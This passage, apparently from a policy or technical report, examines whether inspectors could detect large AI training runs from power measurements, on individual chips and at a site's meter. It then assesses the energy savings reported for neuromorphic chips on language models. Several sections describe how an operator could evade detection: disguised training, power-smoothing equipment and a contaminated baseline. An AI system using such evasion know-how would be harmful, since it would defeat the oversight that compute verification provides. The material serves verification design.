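The method also depends on a good baseline. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice that error, but if training gets into the baseline, the detector can miss later training without raising any alarms. Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the baseline recording and regularly test the detector with work known to be training. The recording should also cover several days, because in one check a detector with a single-day baseline flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An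 operator that serves many models would have to let the verifier record all of them, and Kimpson did not test how much work that would take.

Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. One labeled every stretch of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one run of disguised training entirely. Differences in sampling and filtering may explain some of these errors, but both sets of recordings came from the same model of chip and the same type of probe. A classifier built in a laboratory could do even worse on an operator's own chips and software.

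### Following the rhythm at the site's meter

A meter on the cable that supplies a building would be much simpler to install than a probe on each of 100,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates what such a meter could detect. Companies keep whole-site power measurements private, so the researchers simulated them, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own for inference. In the simulated site, one large job accounts for 90% of the AI load, and small training jobs make up the rest. The detector has to tell whether the large job is training or inference.

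A perfectly steady rhythm would be easy to find. The verifier could measure how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency and look for a peak. But real training drifts. An overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours, because every step waits for the slowest part. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which can follow a rhythm as it changes:

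1. Take a five-minute record of the site's power and cut it into 36 slices of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. For each slice, measure how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Divide each of these strengths by the median for that slice and take the natural logarithm. This is the frequency's contrast, which is high if it stands out and about zero if it is typical.
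4. Choose one frequency in each slice to make the total contrast as high as possible, but subtract one point for every place on the list of 23 that the choice moves between one slice and the next.
5. Average the result over the slices, and raise an alarm if it is above a threshold.

The score can be written as:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of places moved) ÷ number of slices

Suppose the oscillation at the training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median. Each slice then adds about three points, the natural logarithm of 20. If the rhythm speeds up by one place, the path can follow it, lose one point and still gain two. Inference also produces peaks, but they appear at random frequencies and don't last, so a path that follows them loses much of what it gains. One inference record in the simulation scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues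 set the threshold so that 1% of the records without the large training run would exceed it.

At that false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of the training runs even with heavy drift, and essentially all when the drift was milder. A simpler test that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs, but only 23% of the runs whose rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second.

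A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a site that never ran a large training job would set off about three alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many records. They compared each record's score with 5,000 scores from records without the large run and calculated p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. Each record contributes a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p), and the detector multiplies these factors together over the day. A typical record has a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product, while one that beats all 5,000 has a factor of about 35. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, so two such records at the start of the day would be enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method gave three false alarms.

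The most effective of the eight disguises tested hid training in 73% of the five-minute records, but the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. Nearly all the others would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched. In a small-scale experiment, the disguise required 93% more compute to train a model equally well. With that much extra compute, the 29-day run at the example site would take 56 days and use almost twice the electricity. The 93% figure is uncertain because it comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and other disguises may need less extra compute.

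### How good the meter has to be

Kimpson and colleagues also varied the simulated meter. The table shows how many training runs the detector found from five minutes of data at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Readings per second | Time averaged in each reading | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

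The meter therefore has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A full-second average would hide a one-second rhythm, because each reading would cover a whole cycle of high and low power. If the meter filters out fast changes before it samples the power, it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover every rhythm in the search.

A dedicated instrument can easily meet these requirements, but monthly electricity totals cannot show the rhythm. The verifier would have to install its own meter, for example by clamping it to an input cable, and protect it against tampering. It would need to know about the site already and have permission to enter it, so the method does not help find undeclared data centers.

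Equipment between the chips and the meter could also remove the rhythm. Data center operators have an innocent reason to install it, because sudden swings of tens of megawatts make it harder for grid operators to balance supply and demand. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for each rack (a cabinet of servers) that turns the swings into gradual changes over tens of seconds. If such equipment became standard, a meter at the site boundary might record no rhythm even when the operator wasn't trying to hide anything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. But if the equipment is inside the racks, the verifier would need meters there too, and would lose much of the advantage of measuring a whole building at once.

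### What an alarm would mean

The site-level detector finds a regular rhythm in the power draw, but activities other than training can also cause one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, the chips' own power controls and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. All three decision rules they tried labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time. Large batches of offline inference might also produce a rhythm. A verifier could list the harmless rhythms at each site, but would need access to the equipment to do so.

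An alarm also doesn't show how large a training run is. An operator might be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, and these jobs have their own power rhythms. To check a limit such as 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would have to combine the alarm with an energy estimate, which brings back the uncertainty about chip type and utilisation. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that classifying work from power draw could be valuable but was too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals.

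Some training could go undetected because it doesn't have the rhythm that the detector searches for. The search covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes cycles as long as 20 seconds. The verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer slices. Longer slices would not help detect training in which the chips don't move through the steps together, a case that Kimpson and colleagues excluded from their study.

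The largest uncertainty is whether real sites behave like the simulated ones. Ko and Zhu reported that their training model resembled public power records and engineers' experience, but they had no measurements of whole sites to test it against. Kimpson and colleagues based their inference model on the published behavior of serving software and have not checked it against measurements either. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. Experiments on one chip can't resolve this uncertainty, because the deep swings in power come from many chips waiting for one another. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware. All the 2026 tests used Nvidia chips or models of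 similar ones, and neuromorphic chips may draw power in a different pattern.

Even a reliable alarm would only be a reason to look closer. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove that a state has broken the rules. The operator might have a legitimate explanation, and the verifier would need enough access to the site to check it.

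## Why can neuromorphic chips use less energy, and what do the largest claimed savings compare?

Researchers have reported neuromorphic chips that use three to several thousand times less energy on a task than an ordinary processor. These ratios depend on the task, the comparison chip and how the researchers measured power, and few of the published ones describe anything like the work of a data center. If the larger ratios did apply to data centers, a verifier could learn almost nothing about the amount of compute from power readings.

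### Where the savings come from

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Most computers keep the weights in memory chips separate from the processor, which must fetch each weight before calculating with it. Moving data this way can use far more energy than the calculation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that reading 64 bits from such a memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on the processor takes a few picojoules. These figures come from an old generation of chips, but the gap has not closed as manufacturing has improved.

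Neuromorphic chips use less energy to move data because they spread memory among many small processing cores. Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues (2024) describe two examples in *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers*. Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 cores with 192 kilobytes of memory each, and IBM's NorthPole has 224 megabytes spread over 256 cores. The drawback is that each chip has little memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so it would need more than 150 NorthPole chips just to hold the weights, and those chips would have to send signals to one another.

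Low-precision numbers also save energy, because numbers with fewer bits take less work to move and multiply. NorthPole calculates with 8, 4 or 2 bits, and Loihi 2 uses weights of up to 8 bits. But ordinary AI chips increasingly support 8-bit and 4-bit numbers too, so the advantage is large only against a GPU that runs the same network at 16 or 32 bits.

Loihi 2 also avoids work where there is no signal. Its cores exchange short messages called spikes, and a core does the calculations for a connection only when a spike arrives on it. Spikes in older designs were all or nothing, but a spike on Loihi 2 can carry a whole number of up to 24 bits. Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2*, used this for video, in which one frame is usually much like the last. Each unit of their network remembers the value it last sent and sends the difference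 only when the new value differs by more than a threshold. The receiving unit adds that difference to the value it already has. On dashboard video this cut the number of operations by a factor of 12. The threshold causes small errors, and raising it saves more energy but gives worse results.

NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks without spikes, and its savings come from on-chip memory and low precision. Tianjic, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports both spiking and ordinary networks. The word "neuromorphic" therefore covers chips that save energy for different reasons, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

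The last source of savings is low idle draw. Every chip uses some power whenever it is on (static power) and more while it calculates (dynamic power). *All On-Board* (Nesbit, Michel and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.78 watts of static power for a Loihi 2 board, of which the neuromorphic cores used only 0.22 watts. The laptop processor used for comparison drew 31 watts. Low idle draw is valuable in a camera or a hearing aid, which spends most of its time waiting. It matters less in a data center, where the operator tries to keep expensive chips busy.

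### The usual estimate for spiking networks

Much of the research on spiking networks uses no neuromorphic hardware. Researchers simulate the network on an ordinary computer, count the operations and multiply the count by a standard figure for the energy used per operation.

In an ordinary network, each connection takes a number from one unit, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to the total of the next unit. That is one multiply-and-add per connection. A spiking network handles the same input over several time steps. At each step a unit either sends a spike or stays silent. If a spike arrives, the receiving unit adds the connection's weight to a running total, and once the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike of its own and lowers the total again. No multiplication is necessary, because the spike only signals whether to add the weight. This gives a simple comparison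 for each connection:

spiking energy = firing rate × time steps × energy of one addition

ordinary energy = energy of one multiply-and-add

The firing rate is the share of time steps in which an average unit sends a spike. For the energy each operation uses, most papers take figures that Mark Horowitz published for 45-nanometer chips and 32-bit numbers. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing spiking versions of the transformer (the design behind most language models), lists them as 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-and-add and 0.9 picojoules for an addition.

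If the firing rate is 0.2 and the network runs for four steps, an average connection carries 0.8 spikes, which use 0.72 pJ. That is about 6.4 times less than the 4.6 pJ used by a multiply-and-add. Most of the saving comes from replacing the multiply-and-add with an addition, which uses 5.1 times less energy, while skipped work contributes only a factor of 1.25. By this estimate, a spiking network would still use no more energy than a conventional one if every connection carried five spikes for each input.

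The method remains common. *NAVIR* (2026), a system that recognises speech from sound and video, uses it and describes it as standard. It assumes 3.7 pJ for a multiply-and-add, but this seems to be the energy of the multiplication alone, since adding 0.9 pJ for the addition gives 4.6 pJ. With the 3.7 pJ figure, the saving in the example is 5.1 times instead of 6.4. *NAVIR* also acknowledges that the estimate leaves out the energy of reading memory.

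### What the estimate leaves out

Every spike requires the chip to look up a weight, which can use much more energy than the addition. *STEP* uses a figure of 3.12 pJ for each bit read from a 16-megabyte cache, so reading an 8-bit weight takes about 25 pJ. Adding one weight read to each operation in the example brings an ordinary connection to 29.6 pJ and a spiking one to 20.7 pJ, which reduces the saving from 6.4 times to 1.4 times. If half the inputs are zero and the ordinary network can skip those connections, it averages 14.8 pJ per connection, less than the spiking network.

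This example is crude, because a core with its own small memory can read a weight using less than 25 pJ. But published analyses that count memory reach similar conclusions. In *STEP*, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for calculation than an ordinary one with low-precision numbers, but more energy overall. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) also attributes the largest share of the energy to memory access. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites earlier work which found that, on digital chips, spiking networks save energy mainly by doing less work, not by replacing multiplications with additions. The example shows why, since the difference between 4.6 and 0.9 pJ is small compared with the 25 pJ needed to read a weight.

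*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) made the most detailed comparison. It matched each spiking network with an ordinary one that had the same layout and capacity to represent values. A unit that runs for five steps can send zero to five spikes, and these six possible values fit into 3 bits. The spiking network should therefore be compared with an ordinary network that uses 3-bit signals rather than 32-bit signals.

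They then counted the energy of arithmetic, of reading weights and of sending signals between cores. Sending scattered spikes takes a lot of energy because each one needs an address. Yan and colleagues assumed 3 pJ per bit for scattered spikes, based on Intel's first Loihi chip, and 0.25 pJ per bit for signals sent in a steady stream. Under these assumptions, a spiking network that runs for five steps uses less energy only if its firing rate is below about 5.7%, far lower than the 20% in the example above.

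Yan and colleagues also recorded the activity of trained networks and fed it into their model. For a network called VGG16, which sorted small photographs into 10 or 100 categories, the spiking version used less energy in only one of 12 configurations, by about 1%. In the worst cases it used 2.3 times as much. The spiking version of a larger image network used 2.2 times as much, and a spiking version of the language model Llama 2 used nearly four times as much.

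These energy figures come from a model and depend heavily on the energy needed to send signals. When Yan and colleagues changed this transport energy by 50%, the break-even firing rate moved between 3.4% and 10.8%. If scattered spikes took no more energy per bit to send than a steady stream, the spiking network would use less energy in all 12 configurations, by 13% to 41%. A code that sends at most one spike for each value also saved up to 34%. The largest of these savings is a factor of 1.7. The analysis covers only separate images and texts, which have no earlier frame to compare with, so savings on video could be larger.

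*Hardware-aware vs. Hardware-agnostic Energy Estimation for SNN in Space Applications* (2025) shows that the energy advantage of spiking networks depends on the hardware. Counting operations alone gave them a consistent advantage of about 50%. When the analysis included memory, the advantage was 50–80% if reading external memory used 100 times as much energy as reading internal memory. With other assumptions about that ratio, the advantage shrank, and in some cases the spiking network used more energy.

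### What researchers have measured

Measurements on real chips avoid these modeling problems, and some show much larger savings than the estimates do. The table lists results from Shrestha and colleagues, Nesbit and colleagues, and the collection by Vogginger and colleagues.

| Task | Neuromorphic chip | Comparison chip | Reported energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to balance a pole | Loihi 2 | Laptop processor | Over 1,000× |
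| Splitting sound into frequencies | Loihi 2 | Intel Core i9 processor | Over 1,500× |
| Steering a car from dashboard video | Loihi 2 | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Over 150× |
| Removing noise from speech | Loihi 2 | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | 74× |
| Classifying images | Tianjic | Nvidia V100 | 39× |
| Recognising hand gestures | Loihi | Nvidia Jetson Nano | 29× |
| Marking regions in images | Loihi | Nvidia GeForce RTX 2080 | 3× |

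The Jetson computers are small Nvidia boards for robots and cameras. The V100 is the only data center GPU among the comparison chips in the table.

### One input at a time

All the ratios that Vogginger and colleagues collected are for a batch size of one, meaning that the chip finishes one input before it starts the next. A GPU is least efficient at this batch size because it fetches the weights from memory for a single input and leaves much of its hardware idle. If it processes 16 inputs together, it can fetch each weight once and use it 16 times. Its energy per input then falls, while that of neuromorphic chips stays about the same.

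The car-steering test shows the size of the effect. The network, PilotNet, has about 351,000 parameters and predicts the steering angle from each video frame. Shrestha and colleagues measured 0.09 millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule) per frame on Loihi 2. The Jetson used 13.72 mJ per frame when it processed frames one at a time with 8-bit numbers, but 5.31 mJ per frame in batches of 16.

The 0.09 mJ figure also applies only when the frames are already in the chip's memory. When the researchers streamed the frames in from outside, Loihi 2 used 1.26 mJ, because it drew static power while waiting for data over a slow interface. Intel's researchers attribute the slow interface to their software, so a later version could be faster.

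*Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) repeated the test with Intel's trained network and newer software. With streaming, the result was 1.31 mJ, close to Intel's figure. Without streaming, it was 1.06 mJ, 12 times Intel's figure for that case. The likely reason is that Intel's test kept about nine frames in the chip at once, one in each layer of the network, so the frames shared the chip's power draw, while the re-run seems to have counted the whole draw toward one frame at a time.

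| Loihi 2 measurement | Saving against the Jetson, one frame at a time | Saving against the Jetson, 16 frames together |
|---|---|---|
| Frames already on the chip (0.09 mJ) | 152× | 59× |
| Frames streamed in (1.26 mJ) | 11× | 4× |
| Re-run, frames already on the chip (1.06 mJ) | 13× | 5× |

The saving on this one task therefore ranges from four to 152 times. The first column applies to a car, since a driver can't wait for the computer to collect 16 frames. The second column fits a data center better, since it can group requests that arrive from many users at once.

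A speech test gave a similar result. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), Loihi 2 used 32 times less energy than a Jetson Orin Nano to remove noise from audio, one 8-millisecond slice at a time. When the Jetson processed ten slices together, the ratio dropped to 3.3. Processing slices together is practical for stored recordings, but the delay would be too long for live audio in a headset.

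Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. For single inputs, a spiking network with a firing rate of 10% over four steps used less energy than its non-spiking counterpart as long as signals traveled less than about half a hop on average (a hop is the step from one core to its neighbor). With batches of 64, it kept that advantage only below about a twentieth of a hop, so nearly all communication would have to stay inside a single core.

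### Chip power and system power

The claimed saving of more than 1,000 times for pole balancing is based on dynamic power alone. In this task, a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Nesbit and colleagues ran both the learning program and the simulated cart on Loihi 2, then compared the chip with a laptop processor doing the same work. Each training step used 1.32 microjoules of dynamic energy on Loihi 2 and 1,948 on the laptop processor, a ratio of nearly 1,500.

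Including static power, the board used 105 microjoules and the laptop processor used 7,024, a ratio of 67. Nearly 99% of the board's energy was static, and most of that went to ordinary processor cores that share the board with the neuromorphic ones. The saving is still large, and it is the one an electricity meter would register.

Comparing total power instead of dynamic power can also make the claimed saving larger. In the noise-removal test by Shrestha and colleagues, the Jetson used 2,143 mJ for each second of sound, but only 95 mJ of that was dynamic, because a single audio stream left it nearly idle. The neuromorphic chip used 74 times less total energy and 27 times less dynamic energy. A GPU serving many streams at once would spread its static power among them, which would lower the total-energy ratio.

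Neuromorphic chips also need other hardware to work. In the large systems that Vogginger and colleagues reviewed, ordinary computers load the networks and prepare the data, and other chips pass the signals along. Vogginger and colleagues say that tests of data center systems must include the power these parts use, which can add substantially to the total when the neuromorphic chips draw so little.

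### What the comparison chip was doing

Some comparisons give the two chips different work. In the noise-removal test, Loihi 2 ran Intel's network with 526,000 parameters at 8 bits, while the Jetson ran Microsoft's network with 2.7 million parameters at 32 bits. Intel's network needs about a tenth of the computation and removed noise slightly better. Someone who wants clean sound does save energy, but much of the saving comes from the smaller network, which might also have saved energy on the Jetson.

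The chips being compared can also differ in precision. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that in a test of NorthPole on a language model, the GPUs used 16-bit signals and NorthPole used 4-bit signals. The audio test with ten slices had a similar mismatch, and the paper reporting it acknowledged that a better low-precision version for the Jetson could narrow the gap.

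The neuromorphic chips' results are also sometimes worse. On the steering task, the squared error was 0.035 on Loihi 2 and 0.025 on the Jetson with 8-bit numbers. At best, 36% of the programs that learned pole balancing on Loihi 2 solved the task, compared with 62% on the laptop processor, probably because Loihi 2 calculates with less precision. The frequency analysis with the 1,500-fold saving produced only an approximation of the sound, and the Intel processor finished nearly twice as fast.

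Sometimes the GPU in the comparison runs a program poorly suited to it. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023) reports that Loihi used 1,000 to 10,000 times less energy than a Jetson Nano to process a drone's camera signals. But the Jetson was simulating the spiking network in software, and the researchers note that GPUs are not built for this and that an ordinary network would have been more efficient on the Jetson. The result shows that neuromorphic chips run spiking networks very efficiently, but not how much energy they would save over the best ordinary way of guiding a drone.

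Very small tasks can also exaggerate the savings. The pole-balancing program learns a table of 144 numbers. When Nesbit and colleagues ran it on a data center GPU with standard software, the GPU used about 1,000 times as much energy as Loihi 2 and took about ten times as long. They did not present this as a fair comparison, since a GPU that can do thousands of calculations in parallel has no advantage on a problem with so little to calculate. Training a large language model keeps the GPU busy, so the GPU should waste far less energy and the saving should be far smaller.

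The age of the comparison chip matters too. The Tianjic result dates from 2020, and at Epoch AI's trend of 1.26 times a year, GPUs would have become about four times as efficient by 2026, reducing a 39-fold saving to about tenfold. Vogginger and colleagues defend comparing chips of the same period, because it would be unfair to set a five-year-old neuromorphic chip against a new GPU. That is reasonable for judging a design, but a verifier needs to compare the best neuromorphic hardware an operator could install now with the GPUs the verifier would otherwise expect to find.

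Slowness can also offset an energy saving. In the test that marked regions in images, Loihi used a third as much energy as the GPU but took about 90 times as long per image. An operator would probably need many more chips to match the GPU's hourly output.

### NeuroBench

Kashif and colleagues describe earlier neuromorphic testing as fragmented. Research groups reported results in different units and often chose tasks that suited their own chips. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common set of tests, with one track for algorithms and another for complete systems. About 100 researchers from universities and companies, including Intel, helped design it.

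The algorithm track leaves out hardware and measures a network's memory use, the share of its units that are active, and its operations, with separate totals for additions and multiply-and-adds. In one task, networks predict a monkey's movements from recordings of its brain. For one of the two animals, a simple spiking network was as accurate as the ordinary one and needed 276 additions per prediction, compared with the ordinary network's 3,836 multiply-and-adds. By the usual estimate, this would be a 71-fold energy saving. If reading the weight used most of the energy in every operation, the saving would be about 14-fold, before counting the energy to update each unit's running total. This case favors spikes because, on average, only about 0.3% of the units were active at each step. A more accurate spiking network for the same task needed roughly 100 times as many operations as the simple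 one.

The gains were less clear on a harder task, finding objects in the output of a camera that records only changes in brightness. A partly spiking network needed about 15% of the operations of the best ordinary network, but its accuracy score was 0.27, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary network. Nearly all the operations it did perform were ordinary multiply-and-adds. The share of inactive units is also a poor guide to energy use. About 63% of the ordinary network's units had an output of zero, but it still had to perform 87% of its operations, partly because a later processing step turned many of the zeros into other numbers.

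The system track measures speed and energy on real hardware, and its rules address several of the problems above. Participants must report power along with speed and measure the whole task, including data preparation, which neuromorphic chips often leave to another processor. However, they may use any network and need not reach a minimum accuracy, although the results table groups entries by accuracy. Because the hardware varies so much, Yik and colleagues do not prescribe a single method for measuring power, but they ask participants to document the one they used.

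The first version has two system tests. In one, a chip classifies one-second recordings as coming from an airport, a street, a bus or a park. It receives one recording at a time, so the test does not measure what a GPU would gain from processing recordings in batches. The other test is an optimization problem. Neither involves training a neural network or generating text, the work a verifier would most want to measure.

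## How much energy have neuromorphic systems saved on language models and in data centers?

Few groups have measured how much energy a language model uses on neuromorphic chips. In their tests, the chips used from about 1/25 as much energy as a GPU to four times as much, depending mainly on how busy the GPU was. The largest model with a published power reading on these chips has 8 billion parameters, and no data center operator seems to have reported lower electricity use from using them.

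### A 370-million-parameter model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They ran a 370-million-parameter model that avoids the large matrix multiplications in ordinary language models. Each weight has one of three values (a fixed number, its negative or zero), so the chip can add or subtract a signal instead of multiplying it. The model also carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, while a transformer uses all the earlier text at each step and needs more energy as the text grows.

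The model has 24 blocks, and each one fills a Loihi 2 chip. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the researchers tested reading and writing separately. When the model reads a prompt, a new token can enter the first chip while earlier tokens are still passing through the others. When it writes, it must finish each token before starting the next.

For comparison, they ran two transformers of similar size on the Jetson Orin Nano, the small Nvidia board from the video and audio tests. They also ran the 370-million-parameter model and a transformer of the same size on an H100. All the systems handled one text at a time. The table gives the energy per token in millijoules, with ranges for texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

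| Hardware and model | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, 400-million-parameter transformer | 719–1,200 | 6.8–11.7 |
| Jetson, 500-million-parameter transformer | 785–1,200 | 4.4–17.9 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 9,800–10,100 | 0.9–6.1 |
| H100, 370-million-parameter transformer | 5,500–8,200 | 3.8–11.3 |

Loihi 2 used about half as much energy to write a token as the Jetson did at its best, and was almost three times as fast. With 16,000 tokens, it used about a third as much energy, because the transformers slowed down and Loihi 2 didn't. The saving was smaller for reading tokens, where the Jetson used only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much energy as Loihi 2.

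Abreu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The model on Loihi 2 averaged about 40% on six language and reasoning tests, compared with 51% for the 500-million-parameter transformer, though better training might close some of that gap. The Jetson also calculated with 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals.

The Loihi 2 figure leaves out the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Converting the output into words would take another seven chips. If power rose in proportion to the number of chips, the energy saving when writing text would drop to about 1.4 times, and the Jetson would need slightly less energy than Loihi 2 to read with the 500-million-parameter transformer. The researchers expect later improvements to outweigh this extra power.

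### What the H100 was doing

The H100 results look more relevant to data centers, and they include the biggest saving in the table. Loihi 2 used 14 times less energy to generate text than the H100 did running a transformer, and about 25 times less than the H100 running the same model as Loihi 2. But the H100 was barely used. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the transformer, at 22 tokens a second, used about 0.002% of the chip's peak speed, while the chip still drew around 120 watts. An operator would serve many users on it at once, and most of that power would then do useful work.

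Reading a prompt makes fuller use of the H100, which can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. On the same model, the H100 used less energy than Loihi 2 to read prompts of 4,000 tokens or more, and only a quarter as much at 16,000 tokens, even though it processed one prompt at a time instead of a batch.

Loihi 2 also wastes energy on idle hardware. It used about 110 times as much energy to write a token as to read one, although the calculation is nearly the same. While the model writes, only one of the 24 chips calculates at a time, and the other 23 still draw static power.

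Idle chips also make estimates from small tests unreliable. Before building the full system, Abreu and colleagues ran one block on one chip and calculated how much energy 24 chips would use, allowing for their static power. The calculation gave 59 millijoules per written token, but the real system used 405, nearly seven times as much. Part of the difference comes from sending signals between chips, which the estimate ignored. The researchers think more optimization can bring the full system closer to 59 millijoules.

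*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses the 24-chip measurements to calculate the effect of having fewer of the model's units active. On average, the trained model would need only a fifth of the multiply-and-adds, and energy would fall by a further factor of 5.4 for writing and 3.5 for reading. Writing a token would then take about 75 millijoules, nearly ten times less than on the Jetson. The earlier estimate was off by a factor of seven, so this one needs to be tested on real chips.

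*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) says that, in earlier work, multi-chip Loihi 2 systems used up to 10 times less energy than small GPUs and ran at four times the speed, for a model with three-valued weights and 16-bit signals. But the direct measurement on 24 chips, for a model with the same kind of weights and signals, showed only about two times less energy and three times the speed.

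### A recurrent model on SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker2, a chip from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, has 152 small processor cores, each with its own memory. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip* (Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues, 2023) reports its best-known language result. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, with three layers of up to 1,350 units. A unit sends a signal only when its internal value passes a threshold. The network was too big for the chip, so the researchers removed 95% of its weights, which left about 13 megabytes.

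On the same input, SpiNNaker2 used 0.065 joules and an Nvidia A100 used 1.19, about 18 times as much. Both chips ran the same network with 32-bit numbers and predicted words equally well, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The A100 finished more than eight times sooner, but it drew 60 watts, compared with its rated power of 400.

SpiNNaker2's reported power was 0.39 watts. That figure probably excludes the external memory and the rest of the board, because Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, later measured 0.42 watts for the chip with all its cores running an ordinary test program at low voltage.

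SpiNNaker2's memory was too small to test the language model on more than one text at a time, but Nazeer and colleagues tried a larger batch on a gesture-recognition task. With single inputs, SpiNNaker2 used a third as much energy as the A100. With six inputs together, the A100's energy per input fell from 67 to 11 millijoules, while SpiNNaker2 stayed at 23, twice as much. The A100 drew 61 watts in both cases but did six times the work with the larger batch. If batching had the same effect on the language model, a batch of about 18 texts would cancel SpiNNaker2's 18-fold saving, and a busy data center can easily process 18 texts together.

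### IBM's NorthPole server and rack

NorthPole is the neuromorphic chip closest to data center work, because IBM has built it into ordinary servers and tested it with many users. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards in one server. Kashif and colleagues report substantially higher energy efficiency and lower delay than four types of Nvidia GPU, including the A100 and H100.

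This test had the precision mismatch already mentioned, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the chip and how much from shorter numbers. The GPUs' signals had four times as many bits as NorthPole's, and it's unclear from the description whether the GPUs' weights were also longer.

The power figure for that server covers only its 16 cards, which together drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens a second, or 24 millijoules per token. According to *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025), IBM allows up to 2.2 kilowatts for a whole server, including its ordinary processors, fans and power losses. At that limit, each token would take 78 millijoules.

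DeBole and colleagues connected 18 such servers, holding 288 cards in total, in one rack. The rack can run three copies of an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, using 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. Each copy takes up 84 cards in six servers and serves 28 users at a time. IBM measured 10.0 kilowatts for one copy and extrapolated to about 30 kilowatts for the full rack. One copy generated 10,341 tokens a second, so each token took about 1 joule.

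That is more than 12 times the energy per token of the 3-billion-parameter model, even with the generous allowance for the smaller model's server, although the model is less than three times the size. The larger model's signals have twice as many bits, but the cards also seem to be idle much of the time. Each request passes through the cards one at a time, so 28 requests can keep only about a third of the 84 cards busy while the model writes. IBM couldn't just add users, because the cards' limited memory also has to hold each user's conversation. When the researchers doubled the conversation length to about 4,000 tokens, the number of users fell to 14 and the output halved.

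The ordinary servers also use much of the electricity. Each draws 615 watts when idle, so six draw 3.7 kilowatts, more than a third of the total, before any NorthPole card starts computing.

The rack paper doesn't compare its energy use with a GPU's, but a rough comparison is possible. Generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations. The example site with 100,000 H100s uses 130 MW of IT power, including servers, network and storage. At the chips' peak speed, that works out to 0.02 joules per token. An H100 would therefore use less energy per token than the NorthPole rack if it ran at more than about 2% of its peak speed.

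GPUs run far below peak when they generate text because memory can't deliver the weights fast enough, as Patel and Singh explain. Batching requests from dozens of users eases the problem, so an H100 running large batches may need less energy than NorthPole, though only a side-by-side test could settle it. NorthPole's clearer advantage is speed, since each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds.

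### Operations per joule at full speed

A verifier would put peak efficiency into the conversion formula, and neuromorphic chips differ little from GPUs by that measure. Scholze and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on SpiNNaker2, with all the data in the chip's own memory. They list 2.7 trillion for both NorthPole and the Jetson Orin Nano, and more than 5 trillion for a design by the British company Arm. An H100 at its rated 700 watts reaches 2.8 trillion. Small differences between these figures mean nothing, because most are manufacturers' ratings and they mix whole-number and floating-point arithmetic.

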